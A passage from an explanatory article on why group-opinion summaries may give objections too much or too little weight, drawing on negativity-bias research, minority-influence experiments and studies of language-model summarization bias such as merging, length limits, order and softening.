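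Supporters of a proposal can complain too. A resident who wants the street closed may write about the current fumes, speeding and noise. If bad things are more varied than good ones, the variety helps whichever side spends more time describing what is wrong, and that may be the supporters.

### Where good is stronger, and whether there is one bias

Positive information has the advantage in some areas. In a study of more than 20 languages, speakers in every culture used "good" more often and in more contexts than "bad". Positive words also tend to name the whole scale. For example, English speakers ask how happy someone is when they want to know where the person falls between happy and sad. Researchers disagree about memory. Baumeister and colleagues see a negative bias for at least some kinds of information, while Rozin and Royzman side with a review of over 100 findings, most of which favoured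 positive memories, and more so after longer delays. Rozin and Royzman suspect that people work to blunt bad memories over time, which would mean that the memories were powerful to begin with.

Retelling seems to favour negative information. *A fiction author can do anything, we're bound by the facts* (2025) describes an experiment in which people passed stories along a chain. They recalled more from stories with negative events, and ambiguous events became negative as the stories were retold. A human secretary who summarizes a meeting from memory could unintentionally make the same change.

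People also differ in how much weight they give negative information. *How COVID-19 News Affect Older Adults’ Mental Health* (2023) reports a positivity bias in older adults. Culture may also affect how finely people distinguish negative emotions. Rozin and Royzman compared nine lists of basic emotions, and the only one with as many positive as negative emotions came from an ancient Hindu text. One text is weak evidence of a cultural difference, but it is a reason not to assume that Western emotion vocabulary is universal.

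In *Rethinking the Negativity Bias* (2018), the philosopher Jennifer Corns argues that psychologists should give up the general principle that bad is stronger than good. She objects that researchers let "stronger" mean almost anything they can measure. Baumeister and colleagues count slower processing of bad information as a sign of strength, because it shows that people think harder about it, but they also count faster processing, because it shows urgency. If either result counts as confirmation, processing speed can't test the principle. The meaning of "bad" is also unclear. A colleague's list of mistakes in a draft is unpleasant to read but useful to have, so it is hard to class as a good or a bad experience. Corns adds that many of the findings could reflect how informative, unexpected or momentous an event was, rather than how bad it was.

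One of the four psychologists who wrote *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* later told the British Psychological Society, in *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, that no one has found a genuine exception in which good is stronger "if all else is equal". But a defender of the principle can use that condition to dismiss any counterexample. The intelligence result looks like an exception, but a defender could reply that the brilliant act was more informative, so all else was not equal. By the same standard, a cashier's theft is not evidence for the principle, because the theft is also the more informative act.

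Corns's criticism mainly weakens the idea of a single law. It doesn't undermine particular measurements, such as the fall in purchases after a negative review. Discussions of summaries should specify the effect involved, because a reader's reaction to a mix of positive and negative information has a different cause from the variety of complaints in the inputs, and the two could need different remedies.

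### When extra weight is sound

In the British shopping data, negative reviews reduced purchases when they described poor customer service or a product that did not work, but had no significant effect when they concerned matters of taste, such as colour or design. This suggests that shoppers were considering whether a problem was likely to affect them. A fault in one kettle may well be present in the next, but another buyer's dislike of the colour is no guide to whether they will like it. If shoppers had simply been averse to bad news, both kinds of review would have reduced purchases.

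Extra weight is also reasonable when a mistake in one direction would do far more harm than a mistake in the other. If closing the street would delay ambulances, that could matter more than all the café tables. The town should check whether it would, even if only one resident raised the concern.

Readers go wrong when they treat the force of an objection as a sign of how many people share it. They may learn a lot about the street from the ambulance comment, but as evidence of what residents want, it is one opinion out of 40. The count also already accounts for rarity. If 30 of 40 residents are in favour, support is 75%. One more opponent would lower it by 1.8 points, to 73.2%, while one more supporter would raise it by only 0.6 points, to 75.6%. The opponent's answer moves the figure three times as far because opponents are rarer, and a supporter's answer would likewise move it further in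 a town where most people were against. Readers who give the opponent extra weight for being unusual when judging how the town feels are therefore counting that rarity twice.

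## When does a dissenting minority move a human group?

In a meeting, a person who objects can repeat the objection, defend it and refuse to back down. *Minority influence* occurs when a smaller part of a group changes the group's views. It is separate from negativity bias, since the minority may be fans as easily as critics. The experiment that made the idea famous involved only the colour of some slides, with no good or bad news.

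### Blue slides called green

*Influence of a Consistent Minority on the Responses of a Majority* (Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux, 1969) describes an experiment that put four participants in a group with two confederates, who were secretly working for the experimenters. All six took a colour vision test together, so that nobody could later blame a strange answer on bad eyesight. They then judged aloud the colour and brightness of 36 slides, all blue but some brighter than others.

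According to a teaching summary, *Moscovici et al. (1969)*, the confederates called every slide green in 32 groups. In another 11 groups they said "green" 24 times and "blue" 12 times, in random order. The control groups had no confederates. Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues (2016), in *Minority Influence*, a review of the field, give the results:

| | Confederates' answers | "Green" answers from the real participants |
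|---|---|---|
| Consistent minority | Green every time | 8.42% |
| Inconsistent minority | Green two thirds of the time | 1.25% |
| Control | No confederates | 0.25% |

Participants who faced the consistent pair said "green" about three times in 36 on average, and 32% of them yielded. The inconsistent pair still called most of the slides green, but their effect relative to the control groups was almost 90% smaller.

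Participants then judged coloured disks alone in a second test, which the experimenters presented as someone else's research. Those who had faced the consistent minority called some disks green that people usually see as closer to blue. This shift was more common among participants who had never said "green" in front of the group than among those who had.

The effect on public answers is real but small, and the setting was artificial. The participants were all female students, they had nothing at stake, and they could see the right answer for themselves.

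### Why consistency might matter

Serge Moscovici's explanation is called *conversion theory*. *Studies in Social Influence V* (Moscovici and Personnaz, 1980) sets out its steps. When a majority contradicts someone, that person wonders why they don't see what everyone else sees, and thinks about the other people instead of the slide. They may go along in public, but once alone they judge the slide as before.

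When a minority contradicts the majority, people in the majority first assume that the minority is wrong. If the minority sticks to its answer, and neither poor eyesight nor a hidden motive explains why, they start to check the answer against the slide, which Moscovici calls *validation*. Trying to see what the minority sees can change their own judgment, but they avoid admitting it because agreeing aloud would make them deviants too. We should therefore expect a majority to change what people say and a minority to change what they think.

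On this account, consistency makes a minority hard to dismiss. People who give the same unpopular answer 36 times seem to mean it, and the group can't expect them to compromise. But a minority can persuade people without repeating the same answer. Butera and colleagues describe a 1974 experiment in which some confederates varied their answers with brightness, for example saying "green" for bright slides and "green-blue" for dim ones. They won over more participants than confederates who said "green" every time, probably because they seemed to be following a rule rather than being stubborn.

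Moscovici and Lage (1976), in *Studies in social influence III*, compared minorities with majorities by adding groups in which four confederates outnumbered two participants. Participants answered "green" 40.16% of the time with a consistent majority, 12.07% with an inconsistent majority and 10.07% with a consistent minority. But in the colour test afterwards, only people who had faced the consistent minority differed from the control group.

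Those people may have merely picked up a new word, so Moscovici and Personnaz used afterimages to test whether perception itself had changed. Someone who stares at a blue slide and then at a white screen sees yellow-orange, while a green slide leaves a red-purple afterimage. The 46 students did not know this. One confederate called the blue slides green, and the experimenter said that either 18.2% or 81.8% of earlier participants had agreed with her. The students' afterimages shifted towards red-purple only when she seemed to represent the minority, and most clearly after she had left the room.

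Moscovici and Personnaz's result would mean that a minority can change how a colour looks to people without their noticing, but they called the phenomenon "more suggestive than it is firmly established", and replications did not support it. Butera and colleagues recount that one team found the shift with both majorities and minorities, and another found it only among participants who were suspicious of the experiment. Robin Martin later pointed out that the "blue" slide let through a lot of green light, so anyone who looked harder would see more green. When Martin used a pure blue slide, the afterimages moved the other way. A strange answer apparently makes people look more carefully, regardless of how many others are said to share it.

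### What people say and what they think

*Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996) summarizes the findings of a 1994 review, led by Wendy Wood, that pooled 97 experiments on minority influence. To measure agreement, some researchers asked people for their opinion in front of the minority, and some asked in private. Others asked an indirect question, so that people would not notice the link with the minority's message. For instance, if the minority had blamed companies for pollution, the researchers might ask whether individuals were to blame.

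| How researchers measured agreement | Effect of a minority | Compared with a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, in public | Small to moderate | Weaker |
| Directly, in private | Small to moderate | Weaker |
| Indirectly, in private | Larger | No clear difference |

Minorities have more influence on indirect private measures than in public, as conversion theory predicts. But privacy alone does not help them. People were as reluctant to agree with a minority on a confidential form as in public, which suggests that they did not want to see themselves as on its side. On the indirect measures, majorities were as influential as minorities, so the theory is wrong that majorities change only what people say.

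The reluctance also depended on who the minority was. It appeared when the experimenters described an unusual social group, such as an international feminist organisation that runs night marches, but not when the minority was just a statistic, such as the 18% of the population who hold a view. In a later experiment by Wood and colleagues, people moved away from their own opinion after being told that a group they defined themselves against shared it.

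Later researchers have mostly studied when people think about a minority's arguments. In some experiments, people considered the majority's case more carefully. Martin and Miles Hewstone traced part of the conflict between findings to self-interest. When a proposal would hurt the participants, they examined the message more closely if it came from a majority. For other proposals, such as legalising voluntary euthanasia, they examined it more closely if it came from a minority. Butera and colleagues report that opinions people adopted from a minority lasted longer and better resisted counterarguments than those they adopted from a majority.

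### How much do numbers count?

Latane and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, doubt that minorities need a theory of their own. Their *social impact theory* treats influence as a force that depends on how strong the sources are (their status or ability), how immediate they are (their closeness in space or time) and how many of them there are:

impact = f(strength × immediacy × number)

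Each additional person adds less than the one before. With N people, the rule is

impact = s × N^t

where s is the impact of one person and t is less than 1. Latane and Wolf fitted this curve to three sets of results:

| Source of influence | What the researchers measured | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 confederates giving wrong answers | Percentage of trials on which a student conformed | About 14 × √N |
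| 1 to 12 signatures already on a questionnaire | Percentage of people inclined the other way who switched | 24 × N^0.38 |
| 1 to 12 people each describing someone in one word | Change in how much a reader expected to like that person, in points | About 22 × √N |

The second experiment most resembles a consultation, because people saw only names on paper. Researchers asked 1,008 people on the Ohio State University campus whether local newspapers were adequate. A single signature swayed 20% of those who would otherwise have given the opposite answer. On the fitted curve, twelve signatures have about 2.6 times the effect of one. In the third experiment, positive and negative words had equal influence, a counterexample to negativity bias.

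When people disagree, Latane and Wolf subtract the weaker force from the stronger. In the town where 30 residents support closing the street and ten oppose it, an undecided newcomer would feel a pull of √30 ≈ 5.5 from the supporters and √10 ≈ 3.2 from the opponents, if all the residents are equally persuasive and t is ½. The supporters would win, but the opponents would supply 37% of the total pull with 25% of the people, about 1.5 times their share. A person who listened to everyone would therefore over-weight the smaller camp relative to its size, though by much less than the nine-sentence summary did.

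That calculation depends on the curve, but Butera and colleagues cite a 2005 review in which similar curves fitted no better than a straight line, except in one kind of study. If each extra person adds as much as the one before, the smaller camp may have no advantage per person.

In the one experiment that varied the size of the minority, three confederates who called blue slides "blue-green" had more effect on six participants than one or two confederates did. This went against an earlier argument by Moscovici and a colleague that a single dissenter could be more influential than several, because one person is more consistent than a group.

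One dissenter can greatly reduce conformity by breaking a majority's unanimity. In Solomon Asch's conformity studies, people had to say which of three lines matched another. They went along with a unanimous wrong majority 33% of the time, but only 13% of the time when one other person gave the right answer. Conformity also fell greatly when the dissenter was even more wrong than the majority. So a dissenter can free others to disagree with the majority without persuading anyone of their own view.

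### From the first ballot to the verdict

The psychologist James Davis developed another way to predict what groups do. A *social decision scheme* is a table that gives, for every way a group could be split at the start, the probability that it ends with each decision. If π lists the probabilities of the starting splits and D is the table, the probabilities of the final decisions are

P = πD

Researchers try different tables and see which one best fits the decisions of real groups. The choice makes a large difference to minorities. Suppose 25% of a population hold a view, and chance alone decides who joins each group of five:

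| Rule in the table | Groups that adopt the 25% view |
|---|---|
| The initial majority wins | 10% |
| Each view wins in proportion to its supporters | 25% |
| One supporter is enough | 76% |

The last rule, "truth wins", suits problems whose solution everyone recognises on seeing it, such as a puzzle. Matters of opinion have no such solution, and the majority usually prevails. In the 1960s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found that the majority on an American jury's first ballot got its verdict about nine times out of ten. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth takes how well the first ballot predicts the verdict as a sign of the "enormous power of the majority".

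Jurors vote after hearing the same evidence, and whatever convinced most of them before the ballot can convince the rest afterwards. The jury figure therefore does not prove that holdouts change their minds because they are outnumbered.

A minority's influence also depends on which side it takes. In *Majority and minority influence*, a Purdue University study, mock juries that began with a four-to-two split discussed a civil lawsuit, and verdicts moved towards the faction that considered the defendant not liable. Minority members offered more informational arguments than the majority, and majority members moved towards them on both direct and indirect measures. This evidence is valuable because, as Smith and Tindale point out, the classic experiments examined individuals' reactions to a minority but little of the exchange between the two sides.

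### Better decisions from wrong dissenters

Dissent can help a group even when the dissenters lose the vote. Nemeth argues that a majority narrows people's thinking to its answer, while a minority leads them to look at the problem from more sides. In a 1983 experiment with Joel Wachtler, people searched for a simple figure hidden in more complex ones. Those who heard an unusual answer from four confederates in a group of six tended to copy it. Those who heard it from only two confederates found more of the correct answers that nobody had mentioned, even when the confederates were wrong.

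In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested whether this helps a group that has to decide. In a *hidden profile* problem, the members together have enough information to find the best option, but no single member does. Groups of three had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates, each with ten attributes. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and each rival had four strengths and six weaknesses.

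The researchers gave every member all of the rivals' strengths but only two of each rival's six weaknesses. For the best candidate they did roughly the reverse, giving everyone all three weaknesses but only three of the seven strengths. Most people therefore preferred a rival. After they had named their favourites, the researchers put them into groups that agreed or disagreed:

| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
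|---|---|
| All preferred the same rival | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, but nobody preferred the best pilot | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best pilot | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong. Groups with dissent talked for about 26 minutes instead of 15 and brought up 71% of the information instead of 54%. The success rate was no different whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with one another.

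The difference between 7% and 26% was only just statistically significant. Garold Stasser and William Titus had found no such benefit in a 1985 experiment, where 12% of divided groups and 24% of agreeing groups got the answer. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues formed their groups after people had stated their preferences, which let them arrange the disagreements more reliably but prevented them from assigning people to groups entirely at random.

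The pilot problem also shows how counting mentions can mislead a group. Suppose each member writes down everything they know. Each rival then gets 12 favourable mentions and 6 unfavourable ones, because three people repeat each strength and only one person knows each weakness. The best pilot gets 9 of each. A summarizer that gave more space to points with more mentions would make every rival look better than the best pilot. One that listed each distinct point once would show the best pilot's seven strengths and three weaknesses. This is the same rule that gave the street's opponents two thirds of the text, but here it would lead the group to the right choice, because the group needs the facts rather than a count of opinions.

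### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

If dissent is useful, a group that lacks it could appoint a *devil's advocate*, someone assigned to argue against the preferred option. Nemeth and colleagues tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of their experiments, about how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant favoured a low award and learned that two others did as well. In some groups a fourth person argued for a high one, either from conviction or because the experimenter had asked them to, using the same arguments in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts, and those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for their original view.

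Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, counted and graded the solutions participants came up with, and varied what participants knew about the devil's advocate's own opinion. Some knew the advocate believed the assigned position, some knew the advocate did not, and others knew nothing about the advocate's opinion. The authentic dissenter did better than the devil's advocate in all three conditions.

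An appointed devil's advocate can be better than no critic and still stimulate less thought than someone who sincerely disagrees. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews in which formal techniques of this kind improved group decisions. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared devil's advocates with *dialectical inquiry*, in which a group debates a plan and a counterplan. Across 25 groups, those with a devil's advocate identified better assumptions but took longer to produce a plan.

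### An objection without an objector

A minority in a discussion has to win people over while under social pressure to conform. Groups direct much of their talk at a dissenter to restore agreement, and may reject one who won't give in. This pressure limits how much people object. An opponent of the street closure might raise only one point in front of 30 neighbours, but could list every objection they can think of when filling in an online form at home.

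A summarizer that reads those forms does not exclude their writers or make them defend themselves, and an objection can appear in its summary without changing anyone's mind. The 8.42% rate of "green" answers measures how often a minority got other people to repeat its view, so it can't be used to predict how much space a summarizer would give the same minority. That space could be more or less than the minority's share of the people, depending on how the summarizer selects and merges points.

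A summary may lose most of the consistency that made so much difference in the slide experiment. If a summarizer received all 36 rounds of answers and removed the repetition, it could write "some participants saw the slides as green" for both the consistent and the inconsistent pair. Readers could not tell how sure the dissenters were. If Nemeth's results carry over to text, an unattributed objection may also prompt less thought than the same words from a colleague who believes them.

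Social influence can begin again when people read the finished text, or when an AI mediator shows participants a statement revised after criticism. They then see the objection but not who raised it. That could help a minority that people dislike, since people in the experiments Wood's team pooled resisted a minority less when it was presented only as a statistic than when it was an unusual social group. A councillor who would dismiss a point from a campaign group they distrust may accept it when the summary attributes it to "some residents".

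## What could make a language model give objections too much weight, or too little?

If a language model's summary gives objections too much or too little weight, the cause must lie in the inputs, the instruction or the model itself. Some possible causes follow from arithmetic, researchers have tested others, and a few are only plausible.

### One line for each point

The rule in the street example, one sentence per reason, leads to a general formula. Suppose a camp has n people who make d distinct points between them, and the whole group has N people and D distinct points. If the camps share no points and the summarizer gives each point one line, then

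camp's share of the summary = d ÷ D

representation ratio = (d ÷ D) ÷ (n ÷ N) = (d ÷ n) ÷ (D ÷ N)

The ratio is the camp's number of distinct points per person divided by the whole group's. The street's opponents average 0.6 points each and all residents average 0.225, so the ratio is 2.7, the same as when counting sentences.

Critics gain from this rule if complaints are more varied than praise, as some psychologists think they usually are. But a smaller side gains even if both sides' reasons are equally varied, because its members repeat each other less. Suppose each side of the street debate has ten possible reasons and every resident picks one at random. On average, the 30 supporters will mention 9.6 of their reasons and the ten opponents will mention 6.5. The opponents get 40% of the text, a ratio of 1.6. In a town ten times the size, both sides will mention nearly all their reasons,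 so the opponents get half the text, a ratio of 2.

Programmers of older summarization software had to decide how repetition should affect what a summary includes. A method in *Different approaches for identifying important concepts in probabilistic biomedical text summarization* (2016) avoids repetition by making frequent concepts less likely to enter the summary and rare ones more likely. The system in *Learning Document-Level Semantic Properties from Free-Text Annotations* (2014) keeps only what a plurality of reviewers mention, which removes rare opinions.

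Today's models have no such rule written into them, so researchers have to test how they treat repetition. *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization* (Malon, 2023) provides a suitable measure. It scores each sentence of a summary by the share of reviews that imply it, but gives zero to a sentence that repeats an earlier one or is trivially true of anyone who bought the product. On sets of eight Amazon reviews, summaries by people averaged 0.22 to 0.24, or slightly under two reviews per sentence. Sentences picked at random scored 0.18 to 0.19, and a summary built to maximise the score reached 0.47. The human writers evidently did not just list the most common opinions. Malon tested only systems older than today's chatbots, so it is unclear how closely current models follow the one-line rule.

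### A taste for bad news

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so a model could pick up the human habit of making stories more negative when retelling them. The main evidence comes from *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023). It reports the same kind of retelling experiment used to study people, called a *transmission chain*, but with a model doing the retelling.

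Acerbi and Stubbersfield gave ChatGPT (the 9 January 2023 version) a story and asked for a shorter summary, allowing it to omit information. They then had it summarize that summary, and summarize the result once more, using the same instruction each time. They ran five of these three-step chains in each experiment and checked which of the original details remained after each step.

The negativity experiment used a story from an earlier study with human participants, about a girl flying to Australia. The story has bad events, such as sitting near a man with a nasty cold, and good ones, such as a move to business class. When ChatGPT summarized it, it kept bad events at a rate 11.7 percentage points higher than good ones. Other events are ambiguous, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, either to help her or to steal it. The summaries mostly turned these into bad events. A summarizer that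 did this to consultation responses could report objections that nobody had made.

The other four experiments also used material from studies with people:

| What the researchers compared | Advantage in the share of details kept |
|---|---|
| Details that fit gender stereotypes, against details that don't | 5.8 points |
| Negative events, against positive ones | 11.7 points |
| Social information, such as an affair, against non-social information | 32.1 points |
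| Threats from a product, against its other features | 52.3 points |
| Other negative features of a product, against neutral ones | 7.0 points |
| Negative, social or biologically strange details in creation myths, against the rest | 7.6 points |

Whether a statement described a danger affected ChatGPT's decision to keep it far more than negativity alone did. ChatGPT tended to keep statements such as a warning that a running shoe's strap could cause sprained ankles, and to drop milder complaints, such as one that the fabric might smell. If the same holds for consultations, a summary would be more likely to keep the objection about ambulances than the one about lost trade.

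Most of the changes happened in the first step, so the results are relevant to ordinary one-step summaries. But the negativity experiment used one story, one instruction and one early model. The bad events in that story may also have mattered more to its plot than the good ones. Acerbi and Stubbersfield plausibly attribute the bias to the training text, but they did not test this. They expected later models to share the bias.

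No one appears to have published an exact rerun on a newer model. The closest study, *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026), passed texts through 100 steps of Gemini 3.0 Flash, with instructions at each step to share the important parts with the next AI agent. In texts about housing and about a controversial campus speaker, arguments for and against kept about the same share of their content, 19% and 20%. Persuasiveness made more difference, with arguments classed as strong keeping 25% of their content and weak ones 14%. When the model passed on social media posts about a change of job, negative posts became less negative, while joyful and hopeful ones hardly changed.

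These results don't support a general preference for objections. However, 100 retellings are very different from a single summary, and this team, unlike the one in the Australia experiment, did not mix good and bad events in one story.

Another result points away from an inherited negativity bias. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked nine chatbot models how winning or losing various sums would feel. When the models rated each sum separately, eight of them rated gains more strongly than equal losses. A model without any chatbot training showed the same tendency, so that training is probably not the only cause. When two of the models rated all the sums together, the gap disappeared in one, and the other rated losses slightly more strongly. A summarizer usually receives praise and complaints together too, though rating money is a very different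 task.

Asking a model what it considers important is a poor substitute for such tests. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), 13 models shortened texts to between 10 and 200 words, and the information they kept did not match what they rated as important when asked directly.

### What the instruction asks for

Some instructions fix the balance before the model reads anything. *LFOSum* (2024), a project on summarizing long sets of reviews, lets users request separate sections for pros and cons. If a model makes the two sections equally long, critics get half the text regardless of their number. With p as their share of the people,

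critics' representation ratio = 0.5 ÷ p

The ratio is 2 when critics are a quarter of the group and 5 when they are a tenth. It falls to 0.67 when they are three quarters, and the supporters get the extra weight instead. If the model is told to list only "concerns", critics get the whole text and the ratio is 1 ÷ p, or 4 for the street's opponents. A critique round, in which participants comment on a draft before the model revises it, may have a similar effect, because people are asked what is wrong with the text.

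The arithmetic is certain, but it is less clear how models fill a "cons" section when almost nobody complained. Models may also list pros and cons without being asked. Developers often train chatbots with *preference models*, which predict which answers people will like. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that in one set of tests, preference models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time. Training with these models could encourage chatbots to list pros and cons, though the tests did not examine summaries of group opinion.

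Telling models to count opinions first, which should help them weight objections correctly, had mixed results in one study. Huang and colleagues asked models to count the positive and negative reviews, then write a balanced summary that reflected those frequencies. They scored how proportionally the summaries represented opinions, with lower scores being fairer. Compared with a plain request, adding the counting step lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 30.8 to 27.3, but raised Llama 3.1 8B's from 28.0 to 33.9 and GPT-4o's by 1.0 point. Counting worked better when combined with other instructions, such as to think step by step. The word "balanced" may have affected the results, since a model could take it to mean equal space.

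### Long complaints and vague numbers

A detailed complaint gives a summarizer more material than general praise does. In an example from Li and colleagues, one buyer calls a card reader "a great product overall", while another explains that the pins in one slot bend easily, block the card and need delicate repairs with tweezers. A model that splits reviews into separate statements could get three or four from the complaint and only one or two from the praise.

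The best evidence for this cause is indirect. When Malon rewrote the reviews in simpler sentences before summarizing them, the summaries from three older systems that write their own text included opinions that more reviewers shared. One system's score rose from 0.18 to 0.22, roughly the level of the human summaries. This suggests that complicated sentences had made the summaries less representative of the common view. But models do not always keep details. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, quotes and percentages soon disappeared from a news article, while the name of the town always remained. A summarizer might likewise reduce the card reader complaint to "minor quality issues". Researchers could test this by giving a model short and long versions of the same complaint.

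Phrases such as "some users" can also mislead readers about how many people hold a view. "Some residents support the closure, while some are concerned about ambulances" could describe 30 supporters and one objector. The wording makes the objection seem more common than it is and the support less common, even if the two clauses are equally long. *Learning Opinion Summarizers by Selecting Informative Reviews* (2021) reports that a system trained on human summaries had trouble using such phrases accurately, especially for complaints from a few customers.

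Newer models may write more fluently but still lose numbers. The news article in Ghafouri and Ferrara's study reported that 62% of residents supported a library renovation, 27% opposed it and 11% were undecided. Percentages like these had a half-life of one to three steps. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that several models, when summarizing medical research, drew broader conclusions than human experts did from the same articles. Instructing the models to avoid inaccuracies made this worse. Writing "Residents worry about ambulances" on the basis of one comment would be a similar overgeneralization.

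### Too little room for rare points

A length limit can reverse the effect of merging repeated points. Suppose the summarizer merges the street comments into nine reasons, ranks them by the number of people behind them, and stops when it runs out of space:

| Room for | Reasons in favour | Reasons against | Opponents' share of the summary | Opponents' representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
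| 4 points | 3 | 1 | 25% | 1 |
| 5 points | 3 | 2 | 40% | 1.6 |
| 7 points | 3 | 4 | 57% | 2.3 |
| 9 points | 3 | 6 | 67% | 2.7 |

Every row has the same residents, opinions and rule. Someone would still conclude that the system silences critics if they tested only three-point summaries, or that it favours critics if they tested only nine-point ones.

Models often write very short summaries of long transcripts. *Segment-level Tree Search for Long Meeting Document Summarization* (2026) reports that when a transcript exceeded 10,000 tokens (roughly 7,500 words), an ordinary model's summary was less than 1% of the transcript's length. At that rate, a 7,500-word meeting would get a summary of fewer than 75 words. The summaries also became less relevant to the meeting's main discussions as transcripts grew longer.

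A model may also neglect a minority even when the summary has room for its views, because it treats everything but the majority's view as noise. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) discusses a related problem called *opinion smoothing*, in which a summary turns varied opinions into a single sentiment. "Residents broadly welcome the closure" would be an example.

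The lower scores for minorities in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* fit both explanations, since the models had to condense 1,000 opinions at once. The researchers suspect a third cause. People who believed they were in the minority often wrote hesitantly, with phrases such as "I'm not sure", which may have made their opinions easier to overlook. This group overlapped by less than 10% with the people who made unusual arguments. The researchers did not test whether rewriting the hesitant opinions more confidently would raise their scores.

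In the same study, the models' average scores improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. But the average covers everyone, so better representation of common views could hide worse representation of rare ones.

Summaries can under-represent centrist views rather than objections. Huang and colleagues found that centrist views made up only 4% to 22% of the text in news summaries, although they were a third of the input. Such a summary could represent outspoken critics well while leaving out people with mild reservations.

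### Who comes first

An input's position in the list can affect its weight regardless of its content. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) used 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supporting abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed. Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to represent all sides fairly and summarized each set in all six possible orders. The summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, for all three stances. The differences were small, 0.02 to 0.04 on a similarity score with a maximum of 1, and two other measures showed no significant effect.

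The effect is more serious in long debates. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested five models on European Parliament debates and found that the summaries tended to leave out people who spoke in the middle of the debate. Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not help. Summarizing each speech separately under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position and proposals, and then combining the results did help.

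Summaries of short comments seem less affected by order. The deliberation study found no meaningful effect of order, and in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) only 5.4% to 7.6% of Amazon review summaries clearly favoured the beginning of the text over the middle. Order harms critics only if their objections tend to fall in a part of the text that gets too little weight. In a meeting that starts with a presentation of the plan and ends with thanks and next steps, the objections would fall in the middle.

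### Softer words

Many developers train models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to prefer calm, polite summaries, the language model will learn to tone down harsh language.

Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, tested this by comparing summaries of Reddit posts and news articles from two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, before and after preference training. The summaries' sentiment scores varied 30% to 40% less after training, or 25% to 30% less with a simpler training method that needs no separate preference model. Human raters also found the summaries more neutral after training.

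The team mainly attributes the drop in emotion to a part of the training that penalises the model for drifting too far from its earlier version. This is puzzling, because the earlier version wrote more emotional summaries, so staying close to it should preserve emotion. Yet the team found that a stronger penalty went with less variation. The drop in emotion may well be real even if it has another cause.

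Less variation weakens enthusiastic praise as well as angry criticism, but there are signs that criticism loses more. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) found that models summarizing life stories made events sound more positive than the people themselves had. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that more than half of the angry news articles lost some of their anger when AI-powered web browsers summarized them.

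The intended reader may matter too. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's study, 96% of the anxious posts still came across as mainly anxious after 100 steps when the model was told to share the text with another AI agent. When it was told to share the text with a human reader instead, the figure fell to 27%, and most of the posts sounded hopeful.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that when models edited essays, positive language increased by 37% to 54% and negative language by 24% to 38%, so models do not always soften what they rewrite. But editing an essay is a different task from condensing many opinions.

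As with the polite summaries of hotel reviews, softening can leave an objection's share of the text unchanged while weakening its effect on readers.

### Which cause should dominate

With more inputs, a model merges more of the repeated points and drops more of the rare ones. Whether small camps gain or lose weight then depends largely on the summary's length. The conditions below are predictions based on these mechanisms, because researchers have rarely varied the number of inputs, the length and the instruction together.

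| Cause | Effect on objections | Inputs and length | Instruction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging repeated points | More weight if the objectors are few or their reasons varied | Many inputs, long summary | List every point | Certain as arithmetic, little tested in current models |
| Learned taste for bad news | More weight, especially for threats | Few inputs, short summary | Open request to shorten | One ChatGPT version from 2023, with no clear support from newer models |
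| Pros-and-cons template | More weight if critics are a minority, less if they are a majority | Any number, any length | Equal sections for each side | Certain if the sections are equally long |
| Request for concerns | More weight | Any number, any length | List problems or worries | Follows from the instruction |
| Long, specific complaints | Probably more weight | Few inputs, long summary | Include details | Indirect, from older systems |
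| Vague quantifiers | Rare objections seem more common, and common ones rarer | Many inputs, short summary | No request for numbers | Errors in an older system, and lost percentages in a newer model |
| Anchoring on the majority | Less weight if the objectors are a minority | Many similar inputs, short summary | State the overall view | Fits tests of 18 models, which did not isolate it |
| Too little room | Less weight for rare objections | Many inputs, short summary | Keep the main points | Certain if the model ranks points by popularity |
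| Order | More or less weight, depending on position | Long inputs, one-step summary | Wording made no difference in one test | Clear in long debates, weak or absent with short comments |
| Softening | Similar space, less force | Any number, any length | Write neutrally or for the public | Tested on small models, with contrary results from essay editing |

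## What happened when an AI mediator revised group statements after criticism?

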